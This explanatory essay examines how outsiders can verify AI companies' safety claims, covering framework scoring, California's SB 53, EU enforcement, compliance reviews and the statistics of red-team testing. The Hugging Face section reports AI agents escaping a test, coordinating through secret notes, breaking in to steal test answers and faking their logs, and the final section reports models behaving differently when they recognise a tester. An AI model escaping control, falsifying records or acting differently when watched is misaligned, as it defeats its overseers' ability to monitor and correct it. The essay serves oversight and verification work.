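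Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its filter every three months. An official confirms that the framework exists by finding it on the company's website. A reviewer then checks the dates in the test log, sees that staff ran a test each quarter, and concludes that the company complied. But if staff sent the filter the same 50 easy requests each time, the company could keep its promise while the filter let through one dangerous request in five. A company can also break its promise and still be safe, for instance by skipping a test of a filter that works well.

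### What twelve companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had done so. Six others, including Mistral AI, had made the promise but published no framework.

The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more reviewed all the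 scores. The team published a quotation and a reason for each score, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers chose a demanding standard on purpose, so low scores were likely in such a young field. But a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the other eleven would have scored 51%, so many of the gaps were avoidable. Some were very common:

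| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| A process for discovering new kinds of risk | No company above 10% |
| An executive responsible for risk | Nine companies at 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Seven companies at 0% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | All twelve at 0% |

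Internal auditors work for the company but report separately from the people they check. The seven companies that scored 0% for internal audit included OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Some of them may well have internal auditors who look at AI, since the score covers only what each company's framework contains. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it placed its framework under the company's general arrangements for internal audit. Microsoft did not make clear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only whether staff had followed procedure.

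Much of the frameworks' wording left decisions to the companies. Several frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, much as the standard for DNA software required laboratories to "consider" a problem. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". If xAI faced a serious risk and left the system running, a regulator could not show that it had broken this commitment. Stelling and colleagues concluded that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify, and that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

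Some companies also judged their risk relative to their competitors'. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor had equally dangerous models with weaker protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. A reasonable argument for this is that a fixed threshold can handicap a careful company while a careless one goes ahead. But if every company does this, one company lowering its standard can lead the others to lower theirs.

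Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment has limits. They scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was any good. A company could earn a high score for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a framework is adequate, though a low score is more useful because outsiders cannot check a threshold that a company has not written down. SaferAI had also helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

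### Longer frameworks, weaker promises

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the researchers were at work, and in both cases some commitments became harder to test. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, for example doubling its speed compared with 2020 to 2024. In the new version, the comparison was with "historical rates" and the example of doubling had gone. An outsider could have tried to measure whether progress had doubled, but could hardly measure whether it was "substantially" faster than an unspecified period.

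xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI had also committed to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. A change like this can have an innocent explanation, such as a badly chosen threshold, but xAI gave readers no reasons by which to judge.

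When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and published a long argument for the change. Its score of 34% is for an older version, from May 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems came near certain danger thresholds. The institute campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence and is hardly neutral,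 but anyone with both versions of a framework can compare the wording.

A reviewer who counts the sections in these safety frameworks would record an improvement, although the frameworks may now contain fewer promises that a company could be caught breaking.

### Rewriting a vague commitment

Suppose the invented developer's framework contains this sentence:

> We may consider restricting access to our models, as appropriate, if our safeguards prove inadequate.

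The company could do anything at all without breaking this commitment. A testable version needs a threshold, a date, a responsible person and a stated consequence:

> By 31 March 2027, and every three months after that, an outside evaluator will send 2,000 dangerous biology requests that our staff have not seen to the filter our customers use. If more than 12 get through, our chief risk officer will, within 24 hours, stop the model from answering biology questions from the public until the filter passes a new test. We will publish every result within 14 days.

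An official can now find out in mid-April whether the company has kept its word. If the filter failed, any customer can check whether the restriction is in place by typing a biology question.

The limit of 12 failures allows for luck. A filter that blocks exactly 99% of requests would let through 20 of 2,000 on average, but the number would vary from test to test. It would pass only about 4% of the time, and a filter that blocks 98% would almost never pass. But some good filters would fail too. One that blocks 99.5% would fail about one test in five, so the developer would want to build in some margin.

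Even this version leaves open what counts as adequate. If people send the filter 10,000 dangerous requests in a year and it blocks 99% of them, 100 still get through, and somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable.

A company's lawyers would probably prefer the original sentence. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, so every precise promise adds a legal risk that "may consider" avoids. To counter this, the law would have to set minimum requirements for what a framework contains. Companies also reasonably worry about being held to a threshold that a new model makes pointless. They could reserve the right to change it, as long as they announce the change before the next test and publish the reason.

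### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that an independent outside body check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. They expect such reviews to make companies more likely to comply and to reassure both staff and outsiders. However, a reviewer might leak secrets, the work costs money, and a bad result can damage a company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues think that practices from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them.

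They divide the design of a review into six practical questions, and for each one suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. The questions in this table are theirs. The answers are invented, to show how the three approaches might differ for the developer of the filter:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could conduct the review? | A consulting firm | A firm with a biology expert | Auditors and AI evaluators from several organisations |
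| What information could the reviewer consider? | Published documents | Test logs and internal reports as well | Staff interviews and access to the filter as well |
| How could the reviewer assess compliance? | Mark each promise as kept or broken | Explain how fully the company kept each one | Also repeat a sample of the tests |
| What could the public learn? | That a review took place | A summary of the findings | The report, without dangerous details |
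| How could the findings guide the company's actions? | Managers read them | Managers reply in writing | A serious breach delays a launch |
| When could the review take place? | Once a year | Once a year and before major launches | Throughout the year |

A company could combine features from different columns. For example, it could give a reviewer full access but let them tell the public only that a review took place. That review could help the board a great deal but would be of little use to customers.

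A company can pass even a comprehensive compliance review if it promised little. Suppose one company promises four filter tests a year and runs three, while another promises to "consider" testing, discusses the idea at one meeting and runs none. The reviewer has to report that the first company broke its framework and the second complied. Customers who see only the verdicts would trust the second company more, even though it ran no tests. The reviewer can prevent this by publishing, next to the verdict, a list of the promises that the review could have found broken.

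In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to an outside compliance review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues point out that such a review doesn't check whether the safeguards work. A reviewer could confirm that staff had written a report on the safeguards and sent it to the right people, even if its main figure was wrong. A narrow review is still useful because it requires less secret information and less technical skill, and because a company that skips its own procedures probably has other problems too.

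### What California can check

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework. They must review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the part outsiders played. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, notes that the developer can put these summaries in a system card.

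An official can quickly check that these documents exist. Beyond that, the state relies mostly on the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its framework. A developer that measured a block rate of 80% and published 99% could be violating that ban.

Legislators weakened this ban before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, one amendment added an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The exception protects honest mistakes, such as a script that counts timed-out requests as blocks. It also requires the state to find out what people at the company knew, which it can seldom learn from published documents.

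The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. A fine of this size is unlikely to deter many false statements. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may be stronger deterrents.

The state can learn of a false statement from whistleblowers. SB 53 requires companies to maintain reporting channels for them and lets them sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The amendments removed contractors from this protection, though a contractor might have run the test.

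The public learns least about models that a company uses only internally. The original bill would have made the risk assessments for these models public. Under the final law, large developers send summaries of the assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

### A dispute over one phrase

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk, but the Midas Project found no sign that the safeguards were in place before the release.

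OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the company conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. Under that clarification, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks.

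OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it published the clarification together with the model whose release depended on it, so readers couldn't tell whether it had been made up to justify the release. A clarification published before the tests would have been much more convincing. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, and vague drafting makes that harder for a court to decide.

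The dispute also shows a benefit of publishing frameworks. The Midas Project could compare the release with OpenAI's framework only because OpenAI had published it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and model cards. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret notes, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

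SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

The definition helps explain how this could happen. It covers a few kinds of event, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which sounds closer to what the agents did. However, there must be signs of a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out is exempt. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, because otherwise a company would have to report every successful test for deception. It is much more doubtful that the exemption should apply to a cybersecurity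 test whose participants break into another company. Legislators had also narrowed some categories to cover only incidents that cause actual harm.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Minor reports could overwhelm a small office. But if a company need not report an attack by hundreds of agents, an official who finds no reports on file learns very little about how safely the company operates. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

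The public learned what happened from OpenAI and from outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI gave the investigators access voluntarily and set limits on it. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report could therefore cover what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures.

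OpenAI did notify the European authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the European rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that they require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and specify which records a company must keep.

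Near misses are hard to define, and a broad definition would again lead to too many reports. A narrower rule could cover any case where a company's AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission. It would have applied to the Hugging Face attack whether or not anyone was hurt, and to incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed later in the summer.

In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, after lobbying against the bill the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

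### California's lawsuit

In August, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken state and federal law. By the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation and served the company with a subpoena, according to his office. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

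The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. These older laws do not depend on what a company wrote in its framework, so a company that promised little can still be sued for misleading the public.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

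OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His reply does not address whether the company's statements about oversight were true. A court would need the monitoring records from before the attack, and an account of who read the alerts and when, to decide that.

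Those records are part of the dispute. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. This is the state's account, and companies often argue about the scope of a subpoena. Still, four months after the attack, the state said it lacked the evidence to check the company's version.

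### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that meet the law's definition. If New York interprets its definition the way California interpreted its own, another attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported there too.

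The European Union has gone further towards checks of substance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a job it gives to its AI Office. Three articles of the act set out its powers:

| Article | What the AI Office can do | What it could do about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for the full test log |
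| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | Send new dangerous requests and count how many get through |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Order a better filter, or take the model off the European market |

The AI Office can evaluate a model only if it finds that the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating EU-wide risks from the most capable models. It can order a developer to reduce such a risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

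A developer that refuses access, or answers a request with misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

A developer that expects officials to test its filter has a reason to measure the block rate properly before publishing it, even when the AI Office does not use these powers. But the threat of testing is believable only if the AI Office has enough skilled staff. If it only ever asked for documents under Article 91, it would be in much the same position as California.

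### Should documents come first?

The best-developed defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that because AI changes so fast, governments may lock in bad rules if they set detailed ones too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 offers a way out by making companies produce evidence. Companies know most about their own systems, so the law relies on them to design their safety practices and disclose the results, and it gives public bodies the power to verify what they disclose. Later laws can then draw on what everyone has learned.

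Singer and colleagues do not think this is enough. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser is at OpenAI.

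In *Guardrails for growth*, published the same month, a committee of the British House of Commons criticised the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

The two positions largely share a goal but differ on how long a government can rely on documents before it starts testing them. The record so far partly supports both. Because companies published their frameworks, a watchdog could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, and researchers could notice that xAI had removed its thresholds. But California's reporting rules did not bring the Hugging Face attack to light, and the state had to use subpoenas and older laws to investigate it.

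Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies' safety practices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight of the state's members of Congress told him that the dangers were "hypothetical". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left the audits out of SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

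## Designing a review that detects false claims

The yearly audits that California left out of SB 53 would have helped only if the auditors were likely to catch a false claim. New York's hiring law shows that a law can require an audit without making that likely. The invented developer, which claims its filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests when it blocks 80%, can illustrate how to design a better review from start to finish.

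### Agreeing on the claim before testing it

The published sentence is too loose to test, because it leaves open what counts as dangerous and which version of the filter it describes. The reviewer and the developer first agree on a fuller one:

> With the settings customers get on 1 March, version 3 of the filter blocks at least 99% of dangerous biology requests. A request is dangerous if at least two of three named biologists, working separately, judge that a full answer would help someone make a biological weapon. A request is blocked if the user gets none of that help.

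They also need to agree on a mix of requests. They might settle on 50% single messages in English, 20% in other languages and 30% split across several messages. Nobody knows the true proportions, so the reviewer should publish a block rate for each kind of request. Readers who expect a different mix can then recalculate the overall rate.

Next they decide what would refute the claim. Suppose the reviewer plans to send 1,000 new requests:

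| Requests that get through | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Supported | A filter that blocks exactly 99% would do this well only about 3% of the time |
| 5 to 15 | Undecided | A filter slightly better or slightly worse than 99% could easily produce this |
| 16 or more | Refuted | A filter that blocks exactly 99% would do this badly only about 5% of the time |

Under these limits, a filter that is only slightly better than claimed will often fail to earn "supported". One that blocks 99.5% would be rated "supported" about 44% of the time and "undecided" nearly all the rest. A developer that wants a clearer answer can pay for a larger test.

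Both sides should sign the table before anyone sends a request. Otherwise a developer whose filter lets 20 requests through can argue that five of them weren't dangerous, and a reviewer who wants a striking result can move the limits against the developer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested an AI auditor on models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. They similarly committed to their judging rules before any audit began, and a program applied them. They changed seven points before the first run, departed from the plan twice afterwards, and disclosed all nine changes.

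### Tracing the figure to the records

Before sending anything, the reviewer asks for the log behind the published block rate of 99.2% and finds 120 unblocked requests that staff had excluded as badly worded. Counting them lowers the rate to 93.6%.

Staff may have had a good reason. To find out, the reviewer mixes the 120 requests with 120 that the filter blocked, hides which ones were blocked, and asks a biologist to mark the badly worded ones. If the biologist marks about the same number in each group, staff applied their standard only to requests that made the filter look bad.

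The reviewer also has to ask what the developer counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results that AI developers have published. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. A reviewer can't compare the results without knowing these differences. Even "0%" is ambiguous if the developer doesn't say how it rounds, since 9 failures in 2,000 requests is 0.45%, which rounds to 0%.

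### What 300 clean tests prove

The log has cast serious doubt on the claim, but only a new test can show how the filter handles requests its engineers have never seen. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a test with no failures. If a filter lets through a fraction *p* of dangerous requests, the chance that it stops *n* independent requests in a row is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that fails on 1% of requests has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of handling 300 requests without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a test with no failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. For 300 requests, this bound is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates it by dividing 3 by the number of requests tested.

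Claiming a lower failure rate requires far more tests. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would show no failures on a well-known set of 313 prompts about 73% of the time.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good filters. A filter that blocks 99.5% of requests would block 300 in a row only about 22% of the time, so the reviewer chose 1,000 requests and allowed four failures.

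### How familiar or easy requests break the calculation

The formula assumes that the requests are independent of one another and representative of the dangerous requests people send. Reusing the developer's test set violates the second assumption, because engineers may have adjusted the filter to stop those particular requests. The upper bound would then apply only to the old requests.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten publicly available safety filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. The filter with the best overall score classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. The filters may have seen the public prompts in training, but the new prompts may also have been harder,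 since they were often disguised as business or research requests. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the leading filter's score on public prompts was a poor guide to how it would handle a new kind of attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a related precaution, testing detectors of malicious prompts on whole datasets that their developers kept out of training.

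Testing only easy requests causes a similar error. Suppose the filter stops every bluntly worded request and 60% of subtle ones, and people send equal numbers of each. The real failure rate is then 20%. A reviewer who sends 300 blunt requests will see no failures and may report that the failure rate is at most 1%.

Near-copies violate the assumption of independence. If the reviewer writes ten versions each of 30 requests, the filter will tend to stop or miss all ten versions of a request. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 requests count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 1% to about 5%.

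Rewording is still useful because wording can greatly affect a model's answers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models admit to being AI when asked. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. Several people should therefore write the requests, ideally including someone with experience of attacking chatbots.

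Even a perfect sample of ordinary use does not show how often a determined attacker would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 different requests would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A developer concerned about attackers needs a separate claim about how many attempts its system allows before it suspends an account.

### The verdict and what follows from it

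The reviewer sends the 1,000 requests through the product customers use, and 200 get through. The verdict might read:

> The claim is refuted. Version 3 blocked 800 of 1,000 new requests, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 82%. The result applies to the agreed mix of requests and to the settings of 1 March.

A favourable verdict needs the same detail. If only two requests had got through, the reviewer could have reported a 95% upper bound of 0.63% on the failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), for example, found no false alarms in 20 cases, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. That was below the 20% limit fixed in advance, so the protocol returned "SAFETY CONFIRMED". The paper restricts this verdict to the kinds of case it sampled, but a reader who saw only the verdict would probably assume a rate much lower than one in seven.

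The reviewer can also estimate the chance of a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once to put an upper bound on this chance. As a rough guide, if eight kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 requests, the next request has about a 0.8% chance of revealing a new kind.

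Before the test, the developer should also sign a statement of what it will do if the claim fails. In this example, it has 7 days to correct the risk assessment and 30 days to improve the filter. If it misses the second deadline, a named executive stops the model from answering biology questions.

Weaknesses that a review finds can go unresolved when there are no deadlines for fixing them. Staff at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) test airport checkpoints by trying to smuggle guns and fake bombs through them. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's audit agency, found that since 2015 inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases the agency took up to seven months to decide which office should start work, partly because the process had no time limits.

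The retest needs new requests too, and the reviewer has to report every attempt. A filter that blocks exactly 99% has about a 3% chance of earning "supported" in one test of 1,000 requests. If the developer can take ten such tests and publish the best, the chance is about 25%.

### Testing a few claims thoroughly

A risk assessment could easily contain 50 claims of this kind. Testing all of them would take 650 working days, at the 13 days estimated earlier for a fresh test of the filter. The reviewer can instead read all 50 and thoroughly test a random 10, which takes 130 days.

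Suppose 5 of the 50 claims are false. The chance that the first claim drawn is true is 45 in 50, the chance that the next is also true is 44 in 49, and so on down to 36 in 41 for the tenth. Multiplied together, these give a 31% chance of drawing only true claims, so the reviewer has about a 69% chance of testing at least one false claim. The chances for other numbers are:

| False claims among the 50 | Chance of catching at least one by testing 10 | By testing 20 |
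|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 92% | 99.7% |

Testing a random sample of claims works well against a developer that is often wrong, but it will usually miss a single false claim. A reviewer should always test the claims the release depends on, such as the one about the filter, and a random sample of the rest.

The table also assumes that a thorough test always exposes a false claim. If a test exposes one only 80% of the time, testing 10 claims has about a 59% chance of catching at least one of five false ones.

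The ten claims to be tested have to be drawn after the developer submits the document, using numbers the developer can't predict. A developer that knows which claims the reviewer will test can be careful with only those. The colleges that checked Gujarat's pollution auditors repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, the same share as 10 claims in 50.

If two of the ten claims tested are false, the best estimate is that ten of the 50 are. The reviewer should test more claims or reject the whole document, since correcting only those two would probably leave about eight false claims.

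### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

A reviewer who reports six errors may have found all of them or only a few. One way to find out is to plant known errors. An assistant makes a copy of the risk assessment and inserts 20 errors, perhaps by changing a total or deleting a failed run. The reviewer knows that there may be planted errors, but not where or how many.

Suppose the reviewer finds 12 of the 20 planted errors, or 60%, along with 6 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, those 6 are also about 60% of the real errors, so the document contains about 10 and the reviewer has missed about 4.

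With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%, which would put the number of missed errors between about 1 and 11.

How good a reviewer looks depends largely on which errors are planted, so the result is also wrong if they are too easy. If the reviewer finds only 30% of real errors, the 6 it found are out of about 20, and about 14 remain. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the first errors planted in psychology papers were so easy that AI reviewers found nearly all of them, and the experiment had to be restarted with subtler ones.

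### What reviewers of scientific papers miss

Medical journals have for years planted errors in papers to test reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and short training courses helped only slightly.

Real errors may be even harder to find than planted ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published heart study that contained 39 contradictions, none of them planted. On average, readers missed 95.3% of the contradictions, and 62% of readers found none. Half the readers were medical students, and a typical reader spent about 20 minutes, so the gap between the two studies may be due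 more to the readers than to the errors. But these readers knew to look for contradictions, and reviewers of safety documents often don't.

AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. Litvak's second set contained 100 errors in ten papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. This is worrying for safety reviews, because leaving out a failed test run is one of the easiest ways to mislead.

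In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Three leading models with the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Access to sources and tools also mattered. In astrophysics, a system that had to read the cited papers caught 46.7% of false citations, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such lead in machine learning. Claude found 91% of numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it could run code and 79% when it couldn't.

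The instructions reviewers are given also affect how many errors they find. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave two open-weight models papers containing a total of 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check numbers and claims against the rest of the paper. Half of their text-only reviews described figures the models had never received. Both models are well behind the current leaders, but their reviews are a good example of comments that look thorough and have no basis.

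Finding an error is also no use if the reviewer doesn't report it. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system caught 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. It had identified some of the others in its working notes but left them out of the final review.

### Planted flaws in AI models and at airports

Researchers have planted faults in AI models as well as in documents. Liu and Yang took eight models that predicted outcomes for stroke patients and made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. They gave GPT-6 Astra access only to the models' predictions and didn't tell it about the planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

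It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described real but small irregularities, while about 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. A simple program the researchers wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, but they knew what to look for when they wrote it, and a reviewer of a new AI system doesn't.

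Reviewers should therefore also be tested on copies with no planted errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every planted error and still be useless. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that looked for hidden goals in language models. When it examined an ordinary model that had no such goal but had been instructed not to deny having goals, it correctly concluded that there was nothing to find only 8% of the time. It usually invented a vague aim, such as keeping users engaged. When the model had other instructions, the auditor was right about half the time. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with planted hidden behaviours for testing auditors, but one of its auditor prompts includes the statement "There IS a planted quirk", so a test with that prompt can't show whether the auditor would clear a model with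 no planted quirk.

Airport tests measure whether screeners catch planted weapons during a normal working day. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, asked a source who knew the classified results whether the failure rate was 80%. The source replied, "You are in the ballpark." Fortune (2017) reported that a similar investigation two years earlier had found a rate of 95%. These figures are approximate and the tests covered few airports, but the failure rates are far higher than one would guess from watching screeners at work.

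A planted test is reliable only if the people being tested don't recognise it. GAO doubted the quality of tests that local airport staff ran, and the TSA later decided that the results were too unreliable for national analysis and designed a new programme to replace the tests. An AI company that planted errors for its own reviewers could have the same problem, because colleagues might tell each other about them.

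### When the model recognises the tester

AI models can recognise a tester too. In Transluce's August 2026 experiment, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues based the user's name, email address and background on 280 identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities and ordinary Americans.

With well-known AI people, two versions of Claude Sonnet differed slightly from how they behaved with ordinary users:

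| What the researchers measured | Average change |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had said | −1.4 percentage points |
| Confidence that it could solve a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade it gave another answer, out of 10 | −0.11 points |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence that it would act as it had said | +4.0 percentage points |

Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. In a smaller comparison across 24 models, 22 were less confident with Askell than with an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

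Reading the model's reasoning seldom reveals this. An automated check found that the Claude models mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials. Some older models did so in 30% or even 64% of their reasoning, but the latest Claude and GPT models do so in less than 3%.

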